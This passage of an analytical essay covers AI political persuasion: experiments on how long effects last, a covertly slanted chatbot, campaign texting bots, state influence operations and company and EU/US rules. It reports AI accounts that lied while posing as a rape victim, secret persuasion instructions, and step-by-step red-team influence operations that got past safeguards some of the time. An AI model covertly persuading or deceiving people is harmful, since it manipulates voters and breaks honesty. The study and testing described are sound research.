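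Participants were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to a feeling of having learned a lot, so a shopkeeper who hears an invented forecast about the road charge may come away feeling well informed.

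The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to a model or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The model raised the average donation by 21.3p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. However, Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that persuading someone to give away part of a pound may be weak evidence about larger donations.

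### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the participants rate the policies again. Among these participants, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

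A campaign that wins over a commuter in spring can therefore expect only about a seventh of the effect to last until an autumn vote. The single follow-up doesn't show whether most of the effect disappears in the first week or fades steadily. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found no fading after two months in their conspiracy experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that people keep meeting new arguments about a live policy, but few keep hearing about a conspiracy theory they have dropped.

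### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

All these conversations took place because researchers arranged them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose what to talk about. They built a general-purpose chatbot, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

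- One group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's earlier view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do so only when a conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once in each.
- A second group used the chatbot without the instruction.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier experiments.

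Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs and money. They paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

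A standard deviation measures how spread out people's answers are, so dividing by it lets researchers compare results from different scales. The open conversation moved people by about 12 per cent of the scale, close to the 12.9 points out of 100 in the British experiments. The stealth effect was about a tenth as large. Its margin of error ran from zero to 0.069 standard deviations, and the 1-point change in support could be due to chance.

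An experiment with an arranged conversation measures how much that conversation changes people's minds once it happens. The stealth experiment measured how much a secret instruction changed views across everyone who used the chatbot, including people who never raised a relevant subject. The stealth result is therefore the better guide to what a company could achieve by quietly slanting its assistant, but a poorer guide to what a campaign could achieve by contacting voters and starting the argument itself.

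### Why the effect shrank

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the stealth group's conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen one, so the researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. The chatbot would have had fewer chances to raise other political subjects, since only 0.3 per cent of conversations concerned immigration and 0.04 per cent abortion.

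Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that figure estimates the effect on people who actually heard it:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. Some of the gap may arise because the effect fades with time. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14. The rest of the gap may be because the chatbot wrote so little about basic income. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that mentioned it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one.

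On these figures, missed exposure, fading and brevity each cut the effect by half or a little more, and together they cut it tenfold. The split among the three is rough, because Velez and colleagues chose the one-day comparison after seeing the data, and people who discussed money just before the survey may differ from those who didn't.

In a separate experiment, the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were skilled enough to shift views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in a single arranged conversation. They had much less effect when they made passing remarks to people who wanted help with something else.

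A company could tell its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but it would risk users noticing. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the stealth group were slightly more likely to say the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they did not use it significantly less during the eight weeks.

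The experiment may understate how much a determined company could shift opinion, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. It may also overstate the effect, because opinions on most political issues are harder to shift than opinions on basic income.

### Voters who ask a chatbot about politics

A chatbot has more opportunity to persuade when the user raises politics first. Such conversations are a small share of all use, but total use is so large that they can still involve many voters. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports survey estimates that 8 to 40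 per cent of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on the question.

The project, based at Princeton University, also tested whether ChatGPT's answers depend on what it has stored about the user. In the last days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races asked their own ChatGPT accounts the same political questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two other models rated each answer for partisan slant without being told which setting had produced it.

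With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary and cover only what ChatGPT wrote, not its effect on votes. A slant towards the user's own side would be more likely to confirm opinions than to change them, but it could still make it harder for a rival's argument to reach that user.

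### Voters who ignore a campaign's texts

Campaigns can themselves start chatbot conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported just before the midterms that a growing number of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, ran one of these campaigns, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day. Campaigns used them to record what voters cared about and sometimes to try to change voters' minds.

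*Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (Javaid) reports that a person usually writes the first text and a chatbot takes over if the voter replies. A partner at Vector Political, a texting company, told Javaid that about 5 to 10 per cent of recipients respond and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more texts. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in which only 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied. All these figures come from campaigns or the companies that serve them, and they count replies rather than votes.

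People also dislike the idea of such contact. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. Each person was randomly assigned a description in which the contact came from either a person or a chatbot and aimed either to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged contact by a chatbot less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. They reacted in much the same way to openly persuasive contact, whether it came from a person or a chatbot.

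Using a chatbot did not have the same consistent effect on people's stated willingness to take part, which is the measure closest to a reply rate. The survey is therefore good evidence that campaigns risk their reputation by using chatbots, but weaker evidence that fewer people will reply.

Once a conversation has begun, people may be easier to persuade if they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on mild disagreements, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. People might argue back harder about a tax they will have to pay.

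The difficulty of getting attention also limits how much money a campaign can save. Simon reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The model writes messages for almost nothing, but the saving is only a quarter to a half because the campaign must still pay for attention.

### From one conversation to a change in the vote

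An example can combine these effects. Suppose a city of 100,000 voters is about to decide on a road charge, and half of them already support it. A campaign for the charge texts everyone. The number of votes it gains is:

votes gained = voters contacted × share who have a long conversation × share of those who don't yet support the charge × change in support per conversation × share of the effect left on voting day

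If 5 per cent of voters reply and 15 per cent of those have a long conversation, the campaign has 750 long conversations. Half are with people who already support the charge, so 375 people could change sides. Applying the 21-point change from the open conversation about basic income, and assuming that the vote takes place the next day:

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.21 × 1 ≈ 79 votes

If the vote is five to ten months away and 14 per cent of the effect remains, the gain is about 11 votes. If everyone in the city had the conversation, as everyone in an experiment does, and had it the day before the vote, the gain would be 10,500 votes. Lack of attention removes more than 99 per cent of the possible effect before any of it fades.

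Now suppose that 30 per cent of voters use the same chatbot and its supplier secretly slants it towards the charge. That is 30,000 people, of whom 15,000 don't yet support the charge. A 1-point rise in support among those 15,000 produces 150 votes. No further adjustment is needed for missed messages or fading, because the stealth experiment's average included people who never saw the argument, and participants' views were measured at the end.

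| | Texts the day before the vote | Texts months before the vote | Slanted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could change sides | 375 | 375 | 15,000 |
| Immediate change in support | 21 points | 21 points | not measured |
| Change in support on voting day | 21 points | about 3 points | 1 point |
| Votes gained | 79 | 11 | 150 |
| Change in the winning margin | 158 | 22 | 300 |

Each person who switches adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other, so the margin changes by twice the number of votes gained. The slanted chatbot has a much weaker effect on each person, but it gains the most votes because it reaches 40 times as many people who could change sides. Its figure is also the least certain, since given the experiment's margin of error, the true gain could be zero or more than 500 votes.

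Most of the simplifications make the estimates too high. People who reply to political texts may have firmer views than paid participants, and a road charge may be harder to sell than an unfamiliar policy like basic income. Applying the 14 per cent to votes assumes that effects on votes fade at the same rate as effects on attitudes. The example also leaves out the opposing campaign. But a campaign could increase its effect by texting people several times or spending its money on the voters most likely to switch.

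### What covert operations have achieved

Governments that run covert influence operations have strong motives and few scruples, so they might be expected to get more from language models than campaigns do. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian operation. The Iranian operators used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

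The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research rather than AI-written text. The operators also used ChatGPT to help forge documents that were presented as leaks.

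OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The six-point scale measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, none of which scored above 2.

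The high rating is evidence that a covert operation can still reach a real audience, but only weak evidence that language models were the reason. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them use it for campaign material. They claimed to have placed false stories in the news, but people reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate. Another Russian operation, built around a supposed think tank in Israel, was also elaborate but seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

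### The case that real-world persuasion is missing

Tadepalli argues that if language models were as powerful outside experiments as inside them, the results should be visible by now. In the 2026 midterms, American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 per cent of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had produced a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli also cites the low reply rates to campaign texts, the poor record of early influence operations and the lack of any visible effect from political bots on social media.

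Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views strongly. The comparison between stealth and open persuasion supports the point about attention. There is less support for the claim that participants' views are weak, since the models in the British experiments also converted many people who had opposed the policy.

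The midterms are a reason to doubt that AI advertising produced a large late swing, but they provide little evidence about smaller effects. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and an advertisement made with AI differs from a conversation with AI. Comparing results with polls can detect only persuasion that happened after the polls, and it cannot detect small effects. In the city example, the text campaign raised support by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which a four-point polling error would hide.

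Small effects could still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If the city would otherwise have rejected the road charge by 100 votes, the texts sent the day before would have reversed the result. Many other things, such as heavy rain or a good leaflet, would have done the same, and most votes are not that close. But campaigns usually know which races are likely to be close and can focus on them.

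Covert persuasion is also hard to observe. The companies that sell AI texting told Javaid that their clients did not want publicity, partly because they didn't know how the public would react. Linch describes an experiment where researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts changed more minds than about 98 per cent of the forum's real users. They also lied freely. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

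That experiment shows that a model can persuade people who are outside a paid study and don't know it is a model. But the model did not have to win the attention of the forum's users, because they had already agreed to listen. Linch treats the experiment as one of several reasons to think that experiments understate what models can do, but gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects. Overall, Linch estimates that current AI is somewhere between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion.

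The remaining reply is that repeated exposure may add up. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's view by e, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next conversation. If the conversations continue indefinitely, the total shift just after each one approaches:

total shift = e + re + r²e + … = e / (1 − r)

The result depends heavily on how quickly the effect fades. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so about 60 per cent remained. At that rate, a conversation every three weeks would eventually produce two and a half times the shift of a single conversation. If only 14 per cent remained from one conversation to the next, repetition would increase the shift by about a sixth.

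The formula assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, and the stealth experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. The third of users whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings for persuasion saw 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, yet their views moved no further. But the messages were brief, and the experiment lasted only eight weeks, while someone might use the same assistant for years. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated full conversations among the questions researchers still need to test.

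## What can be restricted when the ability itself cannot be removed

A company cannot remove a language model's ability to write misleading leaflets and keep its ability to write honest ones, because both draw on the same knowledge and skill. It can only restrict how people use the model, for example by training it to refuse some requests or closing the accounts of customers who break its terms. Lawmakers can also set rules for campaigns and for the firms that deliver their adverts. Companies and lawmakers have to decide which uses to forbid, and could base this on the side a text argues for, its topic, whether it deceives, whether it targets a particular audience, how much of it there is, or whether readers learn that AI wrote it.

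### Four requests about the road charge

Four requests to a language model show how these lines differ:

1. A student wants a brief against the road charge for a school debate.
2. A charity that runs village buses wants a letter to rural voters, signed in its own name, arguing for the charge because the revenue would pay for evening services.
3. A campaign uploads its voter file and wants a thousand variants of a leaflet, one for each voter profile.
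4. Somebody wants posts from fifty invented shopkeepers who all say that the charge will ruin them.

Most people would probably allow the first two and stop the last. The thousand variants are a harder case, because each could be accurate and the campaign could still be making conflicting promises. The table shows the result of applying each line strictly and on its own.

| Line | Student's brief | Charity's letter | Thousand variants | Invented shopkeepers |
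|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side (nothing against the charge) | Blocked | Allowed | Depends on the campaign | Blocked |
| Topic (nothing persuasive about a public vote) | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deception | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if each is honest | Blocked |
| Targeting | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed if aimed at everyone |
| Scale | Allowed | Depends on the size of the mailing | Blocked | Depends on the number of posts |
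| Disclosure of AI | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label | Allowed with a label |

### Restricting a side or a topic

Banning a model from arguing one side of a policy would withhold arguments that people on the other side also need. A student defending the charge, for example, will ask what opponents are likely to say, and a good answer will contain most of what a leaflet against the charge would say. A ban would also let the company that supplies the model take a side in the town's vote. These objections still apply when one side seems plainly wrong, which is when a ban is most tempting. A developer might want its model to argue only against the harmful version of the charge, for instance, if the evidence showed that this version would leave the town worse off.

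OpenAI divides its instructions to models into hard rules, which people using the model cannot override, and defaults, which they can, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The model's point of view is a default, so they can change it. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), under the newest version the model may still take a side when asked but is otherwise expected to approach questions objectively.

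A ban on a whole topic treats both campaigns alike and is easier to apply, since a model only has to recognise that a request is about an election. Google used this approach for its search engine. Bernard (2026) tried some election searches in June for *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* and found that Google's default search still left out AI-written answers, although its Gemini chatbot now gave them.

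The drawback is that the ban stops the student and the charity as well as the invented shopkeepers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* makes a more basic objection to keeping AI out of persuasion altogether, because people should sometimes change their minds. If the model had never persuaded anyone, for example, the shopkeepers who wrongly opposed the beneficial charge would have stayed mistaken, and the town would have gone without its 370 points.

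Topics also have unclear boundaries. If a model refuses to write a leaflet about a vote, the campaign can ask for an article on exhaust fumes near schools and add "Vote Yes" at the bottom.

### Restricting deception

Anthropic's terms used to prohibit all lobbying and campaign content, because the company thought the effect of AI-written material on democracy was too uncertain. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) reports that users complained the topic ban also got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. Since 15 September 2025 the company has instead prohibited uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes, or involve "voter and campaign targeting".

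A ban on deception is the restriction that best fits the harm. It doesn't restrict the student or the charity, it applies to both campaigns, and it prohibits the invented shopkeepers whatever they argue. Honest campaigners would also lose little persuasive power, since false claims were no more persuasive than true ones in the *Levers* experiments.

A model often cannot detect whether a text will deceive anyone. Suppose somebody asks for a letter from a baker who has traded in the town centre for twenty years and fears losing customers. The letter would be the same whether the person asking is that baker or is inventing a series of shopkeepers. Likewise, a one-sided leaflet that is honest under a campaign's name becomes deceptive if a printer adds the town's crest after the model has finished.

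Incompatible promises are harder still to catch. If a campaign asks for a leaflet promising the revenue to shopkeepers and the next day asks for one promising the same revenue to residents, neither request contains a lie the model could detect, so someone has to compare the requests. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to flag possible violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse, so enforcement doesn't depend entirely on the model detecting misuse within one conversation. But the team sees only what people do with Claude, and a campaign can write its second leaflet elsewhere.

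### Restricting targeting

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains the most detailed rule on targeted persuasion. The version of 27 October 2025 forbids content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". It allows "political content that is crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", provided the content does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group for manipulative purposes. This is a hard rule that applies to any topic, party or candidate.

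OpenAI illustrates the rule with several examples. The model should write a persuasive speech for a candidate, but not a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that stir up young British adults by stressing their economic worries. In another example, a 41-year-old father says which candidate he prefers and asks the model to change his mind. The model should give him information relevant to his interests and the general arguments for the other candidate, but not a case tailored to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get round the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

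The rule is broader than the word "manipulate" suggests. One of the forbidden requests is for a letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. Writing that letter doesn't require a lie or a trick, so in practice the rule treats aiming a political argument at a demographic group as manipulation. It would presumably also stop the bus charity from aiming its argument at rural voters, although they may have the best reason to hear about evening buses.

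OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the company's "red-line" principles unchanged, including its commitment not to allow the use of its models for targeted or scaled manipulation. The wording and examples of the 2025 rule may still have changed.

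The best argument for restricting targeting is that it stops campaigns from telling each group something different, which does more harm than any extra persuasiveness that tailoring adds. A rule against the model writing for particular groups is a poor way to prevent this, because a campaign can tailor its leaflets without mentioning an audience. It can ask for three leaflets for the general public, about delivery times, bus journeys and clean air, and post them to shopkeepers, commuters and residents respectively.

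Another opening in the *Model Spec* is that the model should usually agree to translate, paraphrase or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would not have written that text itself, as long as it adds no new forbidden content. A campaigner who writes a rough letter aimed at one group could therefore ask for help with the grammar. OpenAI accepts this because the user already has the material, so editing it adds little risk. That reasoning is sensible for one letter, but editing may be most of the work for a campaign with a thousand of them.

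### Restricting scale

OpenAI also has rules for customers, separate from its instructions to the model. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits generating or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The ban covers automated emails and texts, public-facing campaign chatbots, and messages written for particular segments of voters, even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. Customers also may not use the tools to decide which voter should get which message. The rules apply to everyone, including the charity.

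Campaigns may still use ChatGPT to summarise polls, write internal briefings and draft speeches that a person will deliver. A charity could therefore get help with a talk in the village hall, but probably not with a letter making the same points to the same people. OpenAI is worried about the quantity of persuasion, and a speaker can visit only so many halls in a week. It says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt, which is a reason for a temporary rule.

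A company can detect large-scale use without judging anyone's politics, which makes scale a good thing to restrict. A customer who requests a thousand versions of a leaflet in an hour stands out, whatever the topic. A limit on volume wouldn't affect ordinary users, who want one speech or one brief.

But the company gives no figure for what counts as scaled, and users could easily evade any limit by dividing the work between accounts. The number of texts generated is also a poor measure of how many people read them. A campaign can generate one misleading leaflet with a single request and print a hundred thousand copies, while a careful candidate who answers 500 constituents individually generates 500 messages.

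The restriction may also help the stronger side, because a national lobby that loses access to the tool still has staff writers, while a residents' group has none. Bernard also points out that OpenAI's election statement, which bans scaled messaging but permits other campaign work, is hard to reconcile with its formal policy, which bans "any use" for political campaigning. Campaigners with lawyers can handle that kind of ambiguity better than volunteers can.

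In October, OpenAI confirmed in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that its ban on scaled messages remained in force for the midterms and that it would not run political ads in ChatGPT.

### Requiring disclosure

Requiring people to disclose that AI wrote a text intrudes least on what they want to say, because it forbids no argument. Disclosure is also useful in conversations, where a voter may want to know whether a volunteer or a program is replying.

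Labelling arguments as AI-written looks like weak protection against persuasion. In the conspiracy experiments, a warning about the model's aim did not stop people changing their minds, and in the experiments Tomaino describes, people who thought they were talking to an AI were easier to persuade. A label may do more to lower voters' opinion of the campaign than to make them wary of its arguments.

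Another problem is that the label shows only whether a machine wrote the text. A shopkeeper deciding how far to trust a leaflet has more need to know who paid for it, whether it gives only one side, and what the same campaign has told everyone else. Honest campaigns would add the label anyway, but the person behind the fifty shopkeepers would leave it off.

Marks that identify AI-generated content help more with images than with text. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark and a signed record of origin in the images its tools make, though Bernard notes that a determined person can remove such signals. Text can carry a watermark in its word choice, but paraphrasing can weaken or remove the watermark.

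### What the two companies would do with the four requests

OpenAI and Anthropic combine several of these lines, and their rules agree on three of the four requests:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Student's brief | Allowed | Allowed |
| Charity's letter to rural voters | Probably prohibited as a segmented message | Probably allowed if it is honest and doesn't use personal data |
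| Thousand variants by voter profile | Prohibited | Prohibited as voter targeting |
| Invented shopkeepers | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The entry for Anthropic and the charity is a judgement about what "targeting" means. Anthropic says it wants to stop misleading or invasive activity. A letter to every house in a village is neither, but someone could read "targeting" more strictly.

Rules on political use differ between AI companies, so a campaign that dislikes one company's terms can look for another whose terms suit it. In June 2026 Bernard found that xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear elections policy, and that Google's election statement did not cover how it would keep people from making deceptive content with Gemini. Perplexity, an AI search company, bans use for political campaigning.

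### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as a dangerous capability and not just as a kind of misuse. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, set out how the company tests models for serious risks before releasing them. It tracked persuasion along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list in the April 2025 version.

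The new framework focused on severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through the *Model Spec*, its ban on using its tools for campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who founded an organisation to detect political deepfakes, told *Fortune* that downgrading persuasion was a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive.

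There is a good case for OpenAI's choice. A framework of this kind is meant to identify models that are too dangerous to release without special safeguards, and persuasion has no obvious threshold for that. If a model that moves people by 12 points is too dangerous, one that moves them by 11 is not safe either. The harm also depends on who sends the messages and how many voters pay attention, and a test of the model can't measure either.

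The company gave up a reason to measure persuasiveness before every release. Rules on misuse don't reveal a change like the GPT-4o update that made the model more persuasive and less accurate, because such a change affects every conversation in which the model argues for something, including those that break no rule. A developer could keep measuring persuasiveness and publishing the results without using them to block a release, which would address much of Etzioni's concern with little extra effort.

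### How well models follow the rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from tests of their own models. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) gave OpenAI's models 596 short test conversations covering every part of the *Model Spec* that applies to text. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scored each reply from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as following the rules.

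| Model | Replies that followed the *Model Spec* |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

These scores are averages over everything from politeness to weapons, so they are weak evidence about political manipulation. The 596 conversations covered 225 points, with fewer than three conversations per point on average, and they were everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Comparisons between models are more informative and suggest that compliance improved after GPT-4o but had levelled off by early 2026.

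SpecEval, an outside audit by Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues in 2025, checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. It used the developers' own models as judges, so a developer would have little basis for claiming that outsiders had misread its rules.

In Anthropic's election tests in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 single requests correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8 per cent, or about one mistake. Zero failures on 300 harmful requests is a strong result, but the true failure rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

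Long conversations were harder. Anthropic simulated influence operations in which a user works towards the goal step by step, through fake personas and invented content. Here Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 per cent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 per cent of the time. A 6 per cent failure rate matters more than it may seem, because the person behind the invented shopkeepers can try again. If every attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be:

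1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a plan once will often refuse it again. Repeated attempts also make Anthropic's monitoring more likely to detect the account. Anthropic ran these tests without that monitoring and without the standing instructions Claude normally receives, so the complete system should do better than the model alone.

A third set of tests examined whether models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without a person prompting each step. With safeguards on, the latest models refused nearly every task. Anthropic also tested versions without safeguards to measure their capability, and only Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks. Anthropic judged that both would still need substantial human direction. The safeguards therefore provided most of the protection, by making the models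 refuse tasks they were still able to do.

Whether a model declines to write harmful persuasion depends heavily on how its developer trained it. Kowal and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI found that many of the models they tested would argue for harmful acts but refused to help with those acts directly. A developer who wants a model to decline harmful persuasion apparently has to train for that specifically.

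An influence operation can also use a model for tasks the model does not refuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Editing a report looks like office work, and a model that refused all office work would be useless. OpenAI learned about the operation from these editing requests, and would have missed it if the company had only trained the model to refuse and never looked at who was asking.

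### Models that anyone can download

Further training can weaken the safeguards a developer builds into a model. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can control who does this training and monitor how people use the result. The developer can no longer do either after releasing the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

Licences don't solve this problem. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models forbid creating or promoting disinformation, but Bernard found no information about election safeguards for them. A licence is also unlikely to stop the person inventing shopkeepers. No company's terms of service can now prevent people from using a model as persuasive as the one in the *Levers* study, which was small enough to run on a laptop.

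Company rules are still worth having because they make misuse harder and catch people who are careless or in a hurry. But a rule that has to hold against a determined campaign must apply to something the campaign cannot avoid using, such as the advertising space, phone networks, social media accounts and money it needs to reach voters.

### European law on targeting and manipulation

The European Union regulates that point directly through a law on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, adopted in 2024. The law has applied since 10 October 2025 and covers local as well as national votes. If the town were in an EU country, each paid leaflet or advert about the charge would have to name its sponsor and the vote it concerned. Online adverts would also have to disclose whether the sponsor had targeted them.

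An advertiser may use personal data to target online political adverts only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. Even with consent, it may not build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity, health or political opinions. A campaign that bought a voter file and matched a thousand online adverts to it would break these rules, whether a model or a person wrote the adverts.

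The charity would have less to fear. It could write to everyone in a village, because that requires no personal data about their views, and the rules also let organisations write to their own members. But a campaign could still post one leaflet to shops and another to houses, because the targeting limits cover only online advertising. Printed leaflets would still have to name their sponsor.

Google and Meta responded to the rules by stopping sales of political adverts in the EU in 2025, before the rules took effect. That protects voters from targeted political adverts on those platforms, but it also removes a cheap way for small campaigns to reach people.

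The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulation by AI systems themselves since February 2025. The ban covers techniques that work below a person's awareness or are purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It applies only if the technique aims to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

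Ordinary persuasion falls well outside this ban, and so would most misleading leaflets. A secret ballot makes it nearly impossible to prove that a leaflet changed a particular shopkeeper's vote. But the ban is stronger than it first looks. Harm to other people counts, so the 300 points that commuters lost through the shopkeepers' mistake would be relevant. An aim is also enough, even without a measured effect. If a company secretly told its chatbot to deceive users about the charge, the instruction would be written evidence of that aim.

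The Act also imposes disclosure duties from August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with an AI system, and publishers must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The labeling duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Nearly every campaign leaflet would qualify for this exception, since campaigns normally review what they print.

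### American law and the objection from free speech

The United States has no comparable limit on targeting and no general federal duty to disclose that AI wrote a political text. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that calls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent, like other automated calls. California forbids misleading people into thinking a bot is human in order to influence their vote. More than half the states have laws on deceptive AI-generated media in elections, but these mostly concern faked images, audio and video.

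In October 2026, OpenAI was supporting the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a federal bill that would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates. The bill would not affect the four requests, because they concern a road charge rather than a candidate. Bernard observes that neither this bill nor another that OpenAI supports, on guidance for election offices, seems to burden the companies whose models produce the content.

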